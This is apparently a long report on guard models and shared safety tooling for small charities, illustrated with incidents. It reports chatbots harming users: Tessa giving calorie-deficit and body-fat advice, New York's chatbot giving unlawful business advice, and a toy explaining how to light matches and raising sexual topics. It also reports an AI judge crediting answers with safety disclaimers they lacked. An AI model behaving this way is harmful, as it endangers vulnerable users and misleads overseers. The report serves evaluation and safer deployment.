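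The earlier evaluations by Taraaz found similar overconfidence in a judge based on Gemini. Respond Crisis Translation reports that its linguists often chose "unsure" when they rated fairness, while the AI judge never chose it in 655 evaluations. The linguists found differences in tone and empathy between languages in 241 cases, and the judge found them in 159. In several cases, the judge credited answers with safety disclaimers they did not contain. A charity that plans to escalate doubtful cases to a caseworker cannot rely on a judge that never marks a case as unsure.

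#### Letting the guard model search the web

The Mozilla.ai study recommends giving guard models access to search so they can look up laws and check that an organisation exists. Its researchers tried this at a conference in Montreal in June 2026, where 35 participants picked scenarios and policies and compared judges with and without web search (*From Evaluation to Guardrails*). The two kinds of judge reached the same verdict 90% of the time. In one case, a search exposed a factual error and lowered the verdict from pass to borderline. In another, it confirmed the facts in an asylum answer and raised the score.

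Models with access to search did not always use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, while GPT-5 Nano averaged only 0.2. The demonstration did not establish which verdicts were correct, so it is too early to say that search makes guard models more accurate. For a legal-aid charity, checking each answer against a short file of deadlines that its own lawyers maintain is probably safer than searching the web.

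#### How much the study can prove

One co-author of the study, who speaks fluent Farsi and has lived and worked in refugee settings, provided all the human scores. Another expert might have scored many answers differently. The study also used only thirty scenarios, and the results may not apply to other languages or to newer chatbots.

The researchers ran Glider and FlowJudge only once per answer and policy because of limits on time and memory. Language models can give different verdicts on the same text between runs, so some of Glider's shifts may be due to chance. Running Glider repeatedly with the same policy would show how much. For a deployer, though, a score that changes by chance is as much of a problem as one that changes with the language. The study shows that these guard models shouldn't be trusted without local tests, but it is too small to rank them.

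### A prototype for asylum seekers in Turkey

An earlier project met some of the same problems with the chatbot itself. Cole's *Navigating Humanitarian AI* describes a prototype that the nonprofit Refugee Solidarity Network built between October 2023 and January 2024, with $2,000 in cloud credits from Amazon, to answer questions about asylum in Turkey. The chatbot searched more than 120 questions and answers that the organisation and its partner, Refugee Rights Turkey, had already published, then used a language model to write a reply from the passages it found.

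The prototype gave accurate and relevant answers to many questions, especially ones that resembled the published material. It did worse when it had to combine several passages or ignore an irrelevant one. When a test user asked what to do after a rejected asylum application, the chatbot explained the procedure for people in administrative detention, including the 15-day limit for appealing to the court, although the user had not mentioned being detained. Cole notes that the information was correct, but a human expert would probably have explained whom it applied to.

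The answer might well pass a check against its source documents, because the deadline does appear in them. The team had already separated the material for Syrians from the material for everyone else, since Turkish law gives the two groups different kinds of protection, but then found that detention mattered too.

The researchers tried the prototype in eight languages, and it did worst in Somali and Sorani Kurdish. Replies in those languages took longer, contained more grammatical mistakes, and were less likely to state that the chatbot lacked the information to answer. Cole suspects that poor translations of the source material caused some of this. The test was informal and the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate a chatbot would be today.

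Support for smaller languages is still uneven, however. In *MaTIAS*, De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues (2026) report on a tool that sends translated notices to asylum seekers in seven Belgian reception centres. The researchers judged its Tigrinya translations too poor to use. The legal-aid charity should therefore not assume that it can machine-translate its information or its policy into Tigrinya.

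### The portability trap

The embassy advice and the detention answer both failed because something suitable for one group reached another. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this the portability trap. People fall into it when they reuse a technical solution from one social setting without realising that it may mislead or do harm in another.

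Selbst and colleagues wrote about software meant to make decisions about jobs or bail fairer. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, so they leave out the details of any particular setting. But whether a decision is fair depends on those details. One of the paper's examples is a development project that sent French generators and light bulbs to West Africa. The equipment failed because its engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator, or meter and pay for the electricity.

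Even within a single field, software designed for one place may not suit another. Selbst and colleagues give the example of court districts, where people in one district have different concerns about fairness from people in the next. Asylum charities differ at least as much. A charity in Milan and one in Istanbul work with different appeal procedures, and their clients have reason to fear different officials.

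Respond Crisis Translation found that chatbots treat government institutions as safe and accessible. General safety rules include the same assumption, which is reasonable for most users but wrong for many refugees. If fifty charities adopt a guard model with this assumption, all fifty will let the same dangerous advice through.

### Whether adaptation solves the problem

Deployers can adapt a shared component, and a guard model that reads a policy makes this much easier than it was in 2019, when Selbst and colleagues criticised software with a single definition of fairness built in.

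*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) makes a similar case about fairness, offering a guide to choosing a measure that suits the situation. It warns against applying a measure in another culture without careful input from members of that culture, and acknowledges that such a guide may be too rigid for some cases.

Experience with ready-made tools is less encouraging. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) cites evidence that practitioners struggled to fit fairness toolkits to their own systems, although the toolkits offered many measures and methods. Mozilla.ai's researchers had adapted their policy to asylum questions, but GPT-5-nano still flagged the phone advice. The rules they quote from the policy do not forbid help with avoiding the police, so the model's general safety training may have caused the flag. A well-written policy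 can reduce such errors, but a deployer still has to test whether the guard model follows it.

### What the deployer has to supply

A charity that adapts a shared policy has to add three things: local risks, current law, and examples of safe and unsafe answers. For the fictional legal-aid charity, the additions might look like this:

| User's question | What the charity adds | Unsafe answer | Safe answer |
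|---|---|---|---|
| How to replace a lost passport | Many clients fled their own government | Sends the user to their embassy | Warns against contacting the embassy before speaking to a caseworker |
| Whether border police may search a phone | What officers may demand in this country, and the date a lawyer last checked | Tells the user to unlock everything to avoid trouble | Explains the user's rights and how to reach a lawyer |
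| How long the user has to appeal | The deadline for each procedure, and the date of the last check | Gives everyone the same deadline | Asks which procedure applies, then gives the deadline from the charity's file |

Caseworkers know most of the local risks, but clients and former clients may know of others, such as an interpreter who reports to an embassy. The Mozilla.ai study advises deployers to spell out such risks in the policy, including laws that may be out of date and referrals to authorities. If the policy contains only a rule like "avoid unsafe referrals", the guard model has to infer which referrals are unsafe.

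The law belongs in a separate file so that a second check can compare each answer against it. Someone qualified has to approve every entry and record the date.

Examples should come in pairs that differ only in the point that matters, such as one answer that sends a user to the embassy and one that warns against contacting it. For multilingual services, the Mozilla.ai study also recommends examples in each language, a statement that language alone should not change the score, and an instruction to flag uncertainty when the context is ambiguous. Its researchers had not yet tested these refinements.

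A supplier could do part of this work for everybody. Almost every asylum charity needs the embassy rule, so the supplier could include it in a shared policy pack, much as OpenAI's pack for teenagers covers risks common to many services. The rule on phone searches needs a different version for each country, which charities there could share. Each charity would still have to add its own contacts and any risks specific to its clients.

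Before launch, the charity should run every example several times in each language and check the verdicts by hand. Taraaz's 120 prompts would make good further test questions, but their licence covers only non-commercial research, so a charity should ask before using them for routine testing. If the guard model keeps getting a subject wrong, the charity can stop the chatbot from handling that subject. Selbst and colleagues warn that the best solution may not involve technology. For example, someone asking about a phone search at the border may be best served by a lawyer's number.

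## Technology failures in aid and charity services

Tests of guard models measure how often the models misjudge a message. Real services have also failed for reasons these tests don't cover, including a supplier's software update, a security patch that nobody installed in time and, according to refugees, staff never asking for their consent. The best-documented failure of a charity's chatbot involved Tessa, which gave weight-loss advice on behalf of an eating disorders charity.

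### How Tessa worked before the update

The chatbot Tessa began as a cheap substitute for a human moderator. Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere had an online programme for preventing eating disorders, which worked better when a person guided participants. Guidance cost too much to offer widely, so they turned the programme into an introduction and eight scripted conversations for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) provided funding, and X2AI, a company later known as Cass, supplied the chatbot platform.

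Tessa, a chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders, made mistakes even though its replies were scripted. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven reviewers read over 150,000 lines of its conversations with 2,409 users. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, and Tessa congratulated them. The team replaced much of the praise with neutral wording. After making most of the changes, they reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only minor errors.

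The reading took at most 60 hours over six months, not counting meetings and repairs. At that pace, the refugee legal-aid charity could read its 10,000 monthly messages and the chatbot's replies in about eight hours. That allows about a second and a half for each message or reply, which is enough time to notice a reply that makes no sense but not to check an appeal deadline.

Tessa also used a shared safety component, the crisis module built into X2AI's platform. The module was triggered nine times during the study. One was a false alarm, triggered when a user wrote, "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations", meaning negative talk about their body. The chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and then got stuck in a loop until the user wrote "I broke the bot" and left permanently. The team kept the module on because it might still catch a real crisis. Chan and colleagues do not report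 how many of the nine alerts were real or how many crises the module missed, so the study is little help in judging whether it worked.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a randomised trial by the same researchers, which assigned 700 women at high risk to the chatbot or a waiting list. After six months, the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Hypothetically, if 85% of the women on the waiting list had stayed well, about 92% of the chatbot group would have. Concerns about weight and shape also fell more in the chatbot group, but the difference was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Depression and anxiety changed no more in the chatbot group than on the waiting list.

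The trial is good evidence that the scripted Tessa was better than nothing for women who did not yet have an eating disorder. It did not compare Tessa with a person, and it excluded women who already had an eating disorder. Those women were among the people most likely to contact a helpline.

### The update and the withdrawal

Cass ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge. In 2022, Cass upgraded its systems and added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. Tessa could now compose answers that no eating disorders specialist had written or approved.

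Cass and NEDA disagree about whether the charity knew of the change. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the change was part of NEDA's contract, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have approved it. Both statements could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody told NEDA about this one.

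The first known complaint dates from October 2022. NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, in which Tessa advised her to eat fruit instead of "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Cass soon removed the advice, but its origin is also disputed. Rauws said it came from the script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said her team had not written it. Nobody seems to have had an agreed record of what Tessa could say and who had approved it.

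Rauws also said that NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If he is right, someone at NEDA saw a generated answer months before the withdrawal, though perhaps without realising how Tessa had produced it. Fitzsimmons-Craft seems not to have known about the change either. She had told NPR that Tessa was not "an open-ended tool". *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) was still quoting that description the day after the withdrawal.

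Meanwhile, NEDA was closing its human helpline. Six paid staff and about 200 volunteers had taken calls from nearly 70,000 people in the previous year. On 31 March 2023, Thompson told the volunteers that the charity would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology and described Tessa as a fully automated resource. Former workers said NEDA closed the helpline because they had voted to unionise. NEDA denied this and cited legal risk and longer waits. Thompson later said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa had been separate.

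At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. According to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*, Tessa also recommended skin calipers for measuring body fat and suggested where to buy them. Maxwell says NEDA first called her account a lie in a post, then deleted the post when she sent screenshots. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots.

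### What a safeguard could have done for Tessa

The supplier had changed what the chatbot could do, and apparently nobody retested it thoroughly for people with eating disorders. Chan and colleagues had recommended reviewing conversations regularly even after a chatbot is finished, because any later change can introduce new problems.

A policy-reading guard model could probably have caught the advice to Maxwell if its policy forbade weight-loss targets, calorie limits and body measurements. A fixed-category model might well have let it through. Maxwell said the advice might "sound benign to the general listener". As with the embassy advice for refugees, the danger depends on who is asking. Eating disorders charities could share one policy, since they would all want this rule.

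A shared set of test questions might have helped even more. If Cass or NEDA had asked Tessa 50 questions about food and weight after the upgrade, they would probably have seen a calorie target before a client did. But a rule about calories would not have caught the advice to Ostroff, which contained no numbers, so the policy would also need examples of subtler diet talk.

A working filter would have blocked the dieting tips and left the user with a fixed message. That message might have referred them to NEDA's helpline, but the charity was closing it. A filter also could not have made Cass explain the upgrade, made NEDA ask about it, or taken calls from 70,000 people.

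Other charities have kept to fixed scripts. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a rule-based chatbot that organisations in both countries now offer to the public. A script can still contain bad advice, as the dispute over the snacks shows, but specialists can read all of it before launch.

### Newer chatbot failures

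New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in 2023 on Microsoft's cloud platform. Reporters who tested it in 2024 found that it gave unlawful advice, suggesting that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could reject tenants with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. The city kept the chatbot online but added disclaimers, improved some answers and seemed to limit the questions it would answer. In January 2026, a new mayor called it "functionally unusable" and planned to close it, and by 4 February it was offline, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

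An ordinary guard model would have been little use here, just as it would be against a wrong appeal deadline. A check against the city's own rules could have caught some errors, such as the claim that shops may refuse cash, if it found the right rule. But it could not have made the city withdraw a chatbot that reporters had already shown to be unreliable. Lack of money does not explain the failure, because the chatbot's foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

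Alaska's court system found similar errors before launch in AVA, a chatbot it was building to answer questions about probate, the legal process of settling a dead person's estate. When the team asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, but the state has no law school. A team member told NBC News, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the team had trouble with invented answers whichever language model it used. Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed* reports that the project, planned for three months, took more than a year and that the court scaled back its goals.

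Court Leader's Advantage (2026) reports that staff tested AVA by hand. They asked it 91 questions, recorded and assessed every answer, and had the supplier, LawDroid, make corrections. After several rounds, they cut the list to 15 core questions for ongoing checks. A small charity could practically repeat a list this short after every update, but 15 questions are too few to establish a low error rate. If a chatbot answers 15 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. If it answers all of 91 such questions correctly, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

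An ordinary output check would have been most useful for Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore firm FoloToy. In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG reported that the bear explained how to light matches and talked in depth about sex. PIRG also reported, in a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), that one toy brought up sexual ideas the testers had not mentioned. A filter on the child's messages alone could have missed these ideas, but a filter on the toy's replies would have had a good chance of catching them, because sexual content is a standard harm category. Instructions for lighting a match are harder to classify, since an adult may have good reason to ask for them, so a policy for children's products would need to include them.

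OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Futurism reported that FoloToy also suspended sales of its toys but soon resumed them, saying it had strengthened its filters and deployed new safety rules through its cloud system. FoloToy says PIRG found the toy "better behaved" in a follow-up test. OpenAI's suspension gave FoloToy a strong reason to fix the failure but did not prevent it.

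### The Red Cross data breach

On 9 November 2021, hackers broke into servers of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that held data on more than 515,000 people. Many were missing, in detention, or looking for relatives after war, disaster or migration. The data came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies that shared the system.

The hackers got in through a login component with a known critical flaw. Computer Weekly identifies the component as Zoho's ADSelfService Plus. A patch was available, but the ICRC, which installs tens of thousands of patches a year, had not installed it in time. According to ICRC (2022), the hackers could then pose as legitimate users and administrators, and so read the data even though it was encrypted. They had written malicious files to get past the ICRC's anti-malware software, which blocked only some of them.

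A security company hired by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noticed an anomaly about 70 days into the breach, when new monitoring tools were in place. The ICRC confirmed the breach on 18 January 2022 and took the servers offline. This also stopped work that had been reuniting an average of 12 missing people a day with their families, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). By June, the ICRC had found no sign that anyone had published or sold the data, but it presumed that the hackers had copied it.

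The ICRC first said that the hackers had attacked an outside company that stored its data, but later corrected this. The flaw was in another company's software, but the ICRC was responsible for the servers and the missed patch. A charity that downloads a guard model and connector software also becomes responsible for installing security updates, and probably has nobody who reads security notices.

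A guard model cannot detect a breach of this kind because it checks only messages. Shared security services could have helped by installing the patch sooner or by detecting the intruders before 70 days had passed, though they might still have missed such skilled attackers. Storing less data would have limited the harm regardless of the defences. A chatbot that answers questions about appeals can often do without names and locations, although a service that traces missing people needs them.

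### The Rohingya data

Bangladesh shared Rohingya refugees' data with Myanmar deliberately, not through a break-in or software fault. In 2018, the Bangladeshi government and UNHCR jointly registered Rohingya who had fled Myanmar. They collected photographs, fingerprints and family details, and issued identity cards that refugees needed to get aid. Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent at least 830,000 names to Myanmar, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could assess who was eligible to return.

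Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) is based on interviews with 24 refugees and 20 aid workers, activists and other observers. All but one of the refugees said staff told them they had to register to get aid and did not mention sharing data with Myanmar. The remaining man said staff had asked him, but he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. Another refugee found the box for sharing ticked "yes" on his receipt, although nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

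UNHCR rejected these findings. It said that staff had kept the question of sharing data with Myanmar separate from aid, explained it in the refugees' own languages, and confirmed each family's consent at least twice. It also said that families who refused received the same aid.

The interviews cannot show how many of the 830,000 people had the same experience, because Human Rights Watch did not choose the refugees at random, and 21 of them were on lists that Myanmar had verified for return. But UNHCR did not say how many people had refused, and that number would have been useful evidence that they felt free to do so. A UNHCR official had also told listeners to a Rohingya radio show in September 2018 that the card was not linked to repatriation. The 21 people on the lists said they had gone into hiding in other camps, although by June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return.

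A shared component, such as a standard registration form, could have improved the consent process. The form could leave the data-sharing box blank until the person answers, play a recorded explanation in their language, and issue the identity card before asking for consent. A shared template for assessing data risks might also have prompted UNHCR to make a fuller assessment. The danger was foreseeable, since Rahman recalls in *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done* having warned in 2017 that such data could be used to send people back against their will.

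No form could have removed the government's power over the refugees or its interest in sending them home. Clients of the legal-aid charity would be in a similar position if its assistant became the only practical way to get an appointment. If the authorities can demand clients' messages, the strongest protection is to delete each message as soon as the client has an answer.

### Comparing the causes

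| Case | Main cause | Who exposed it | What might have prevented or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | A supplier's update | A user | New tests after each change and a policy on diet advice |
| New York's chatbot | Wrong answers about the law | Reporters | Checks against the city's rules, or early withdrawal |
| Kumma | Weak filtering for children | A consumer group | A filter on the toy's replies |
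| Red Cross breach | A patch installed too late | A hired security company | Faster patching and better monitoring |
| Rohingya data | Disputed consent and a partner with its own aims | Refugees and Human Rights Watch | Separate consent and less data sharing |

An ordinary guard model is well suited only to the Kumma failure, though with a specialist policy it would probably have helped with Tessa too. The other failures needed correct information, maintenance or a decision by people in charge. In all three chatbot cases, outsiders exposed the problem by asking questions that the deployer could have asked first. A shared list of test questions therefore looks like a better first purchase for a small charity than a more powerful filter.

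Five publicised cases cannot show how common such failures are, or which cause is most frequent. Nobody knows how many chatbots charities and public services run, and the press reports only the failures that a journalist, campaigner or angry user noticed. The entry for Tessa in AI Incident Database's *Cass* lists 46 reports, all about the same incident. A chatbot that gives equally bad advice in Tigrinya might attract none. Chatbots that work well for years rarely make the news either, so the cases could overstate the problem as easily as understate it.

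### Whether a shared supplier reduces the risk or spreads it

The International Committee of the Red Cross, despite its size, was breached after it missed a critical patch. A charity with twelve staff is likely to miss more, which seems to support handing security to a specialist. Specialists also fail, though, and one failure can affect many organisations at once.

Blackbaud supplies fundraising and administrative software to charities, companies and others. In early 2020, a hacker entered its network and went unnoticed for three months. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the hacker took large amounts of unencrypted personal data and that Blackbaud waited nearly two months before telling its customers (FTC, 2024). The attack affected more than 13,000 customers (*Blackbaud In Consent Agreement With FTC*, The NonProfit Times). The FTC later ordered the company to delete data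 it no longer needed.

Attackers can use a chatbot to reach an organisation's data. In August 2025, hackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams. These tokens let one program log in to another, and the hackers used them to take data from Drift's customers' accounts at the software company Salesforce. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. These organisations had connected Drift to their records, so even good internal security did not protect them from a theft at the supplier.

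Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose fifty charities each hold data on 10,000 people and each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. Breaches would expose an average of 10,000 people a year, and the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 64%. If a single supplier held all the data and had a 1% chance of a breach, the average would fall to 5,000 people a year, but one breach would expose all 500,000. The supplier would also be a more attractive target than any one charity. If this raised its chance of a breach above 2%, sharing would expose more people on average too.

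A supplier that updates fifty scripted chatbots to give generative answers can introduce the same fault into all of them overnight, but it can also fix them all after a single complaint. Clients can also differ widely. Before Tessa, X2AI had piloted a chatbot with a reported 60 Syrians in Lebanon, according to Madianou (2021). An update that suits one chatbot's users may harm the other's. A supplier can limit this risk by announcing changes in advance, trying them with one deployer first and letting the others keep the old version until they have run their own test questions.

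The risk also depends on what the supplier holds. Test questions and written policies contain no client data, so charities can share them with little risk. A hosted filter that deletes each message after checking it exposes far less than one that keeps a log, though a hacker could still read messages as they arrive. A shared archive of conversations carries the greatest risk, and the legal-aid charity should join one only if the benefit to its clients clearly outweighs that risk.

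## Upkeep and dependence on a supplier

Tessa failed after its supplier changed it. A safeguard can also fail if nobody adapts it when circumstances change, for example when clients start using a new word for a smuggler, a court shortens a deadline, or the only caseworker who understands the alerts leaves. Somebody has to keep up with such changes for as long as the chatbot runs, and a supplier can do only part of this work.

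### What needs upkeep

| What needs upkeep | What the supplier can do once | What every deployer must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Number each release, describe what changed and keep the old version available | Decide when to switch, rerun its own tests and reset its thresholds |
| Policies | Revise the general rules and examples | Revise local risks and laws, and check that an edit has not broken another rule |
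| Referral contacts | Ring the helplines and correct the directory | Check local shelters and lawyers, and who answers in Farsi or Tigrinya |
| Language tests | Build test sets and publish results for each language | Test the words and spellings its own clients use |
| Security patches | Fix the code and warn users | Install the fix, and change passwords and keys after a break-in |
| Staff training | Write the course and exercises | Train each new person and practise the handover to whoever is on duty |

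A supplier can keep information current only in chatbots that get it from the supplier. In 2023, Gizmodo reported that callers to the National Eating Disorders Association's helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, now reached a recording. A supplier of a helpline directory could have removed the number for every chatbot that looks numbers up there, but not for one whose developer had typed the number into a fixed message.

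Suppose, for illustration, that the tasks in the supplier's column take 500 hours a year and those in the deployer's column take 100. Fifty charities working alone would spend a total of 30,000 hours a year. With a shared supplier, the total would be 5,500, including the supplier's own hours. Each charity would still have to find about two hours a week, on top of time spent reviewing alerts.

### The closure of Perspective API

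The arrangement also depends on the supplier continuing to provide the components. Perspective API, a free filter for toxic comments, closes on 31 December 2026 after almost a decade.

In 2017, Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats, launched the Perspective API, a service that other software calls over the internet. A newspaper's software would send Perspective a reader's comment and get back a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defined roughly as rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The newspaper then decided whether to publish the comment or hold it for a moderator. By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). VentureBeat lists the New York Times, Vox Media, OpenWeb and Disqus among its users.

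*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers also came to depend on Perspective. It was free, covered 18 languages and answered in a tenth of a second, and Google's backing made it credible. Once researchers had built it into standard tests, others needed it to compare their results. The study found 241 papers that use or examine Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers did not necessarily choose it because it was the best tool, and that they kept using it after others had documented its faults.

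Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains the closure by saying, "As AI capabilities evolve, we are setting our sights on new challenges," and adds that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw mentions that other tools exist but offers no direct help with moving to another service. It handled requests for access until February 2026, so existing users had at least ten months' notice.

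The point about demand is plausible, because general-purpose models can now judge comments. The forum software company Discourse has a plugin that connects forums to Perspective. When a user posted news of the closure on the plugin's support page, the advice was to switch to a general language model. One forum operator had written there that he had no other toxicity tool, and that the older model he had tried was no longer good enough for his community. Another user told him to try a newer version.

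Even an easy switch takes some work. The plugin's instructions suggest warning a writer at a score of about 0.85 and alerting a moderator above 0.9. The operator has to set and test new thresholds for both. The new model may also cost money, and another company will receive the forum's posts. A newspaper has developers who can make the switch in a few weeks, but a charity that paid a freelancer to connect its filter three years ago may have to find and pay another one.

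#### Changes without notice

While Perspective was available, Jigsaw also retrained the model without letting users stay on an old version and without publishing a list of changes. It announced updates in an online group but said the announcements could not cover all of them.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of updates by rescoring old test material with a newer version of a toxicity API. Hartmann and colleagues recount that about 10,000 prompts in one well-known set changed from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models that researchers had compared on toxicity.

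The newer scores may well have been better, because slurs and coded language change and a filter that stays the same gradually misses more of them. But a deployer that had set its threshold on the old scores could have started letting through comments it used to catch, with no way of knowing why. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, and Jigsaw's published documentation didn't mention this limit. If the woman who wrote to the legal-aid charity had described her whole case before saying there was no point in her being here, a filter with that limit would never have checked that sentence.

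Perspective was not necessarily worse than other commercial filters. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know so much about its faults partly because Jigsaw published more about it than most companies do. They see the same conditions for dependence in OpenAI's free moderation service, which has a fixed list of thirteen categories and a single model name, omni-moderation-latest, that may stay the same when the model changes.

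### What published weights guarantee

Nobody can close gpt-oss-safeguard in this way. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the model a permanent shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This is true of the file, because anyone who downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, can keep their copy. If OpenAI stopped supporting the model, the charity's filter would still work the next day.

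Other things may not last:

- Updates. The licence obliges nobody to improve the model. A charity can add a new phrase to its policy, but it cannot make the model better at Tigrinya by editing a text file.
- Hosting. Hugging Face could remove the download page, and a company that runs the model for others could drop it. Keeping a copy solves the first problem cheaply, but not the second, because the charity would need its own server.
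- Expertise. The developer who set up the filter may leave, and volunteers in the ROOST Model Community may move on to newer models.
- Funding. ROOST depends on companies and foundations that can change their priorities, as Google did.

A security update to the surrounding software may also eventually stop an old model from running. A deployer notices when a hosted service closes, but may not notice when a neglected download becomes less suited to the messages it checks, because it can go on returning verdicts for years.

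Published weights also solve only half the problem of unannounced changes. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track the policies they give guard models no more carefully than suppliers tracked model versions. If three caseworkers edit the charity's policy over a summer and nobody saves the old text, the charity cannot find out which edit caused a new mistake.

### When one flaw reaches every deployer

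Many deployers' safeguards can fail together for the same reason, which is called correlated failure. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages, which affected anyone who used it on German comments. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

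One way to think about the risk is as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) start from the familiar comparison with farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field has the same variety. They then show that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

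In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. The firms choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If they rank separately, the second firm often gets its own first choice, and its independent ranking can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. They prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will rationally choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people on the whole without it.

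This theorem does not apply to safety filters, because charities do not compete for messages. If a shared filter misses fewer dangerous messages at every charity than their separate filters did, it misses fewer in total. The farming comparison still applies. Suppose fifty charities have separate filters, each with an independent 10% chance of not recognising a certain Tigrinya phrase for suicide. On average, five charities would miss the phrase. If all fifty share one filter with the same 10% chance, the average is still five, but either all of them miss it or none do.

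If one charity's filter misses a client's message, she may look for help at another charity. The second charity will probably miss the message too if it uses the same filter and policy, whereas a different filter might catch it.

#### Whether different suppliers make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

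Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

The study also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. People who write to several charities could similarly be failed by all of them, even if each charity uses a different guard model, though the simulation covered CVs and not messages from people in danger.

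A later study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The outcomes of some events may have been in the models' training data, which could distort these figures. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions more generally that models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. The reason for a shared error makes no practical difference to a charity whose two filters have both missed a message.

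There is less direct evidence on guard models. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a safety test set unrelated to the PolyGuard filter, found that guard models averaged an F1 score of 72 on hate speech under Instagram's rules, but 27 on people misrepresenting their identity. The low average suggests that most of the models were weak on the same subject, though not that they missed the same items. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that safeguards from different sources can share design choices and tests as well as training data.

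### When one fix reaches everybody

A supplier can also repair a shared component in one place. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, even though Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theorem. For example, they argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm makes all the decisions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most a hiring market can lose in a related model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

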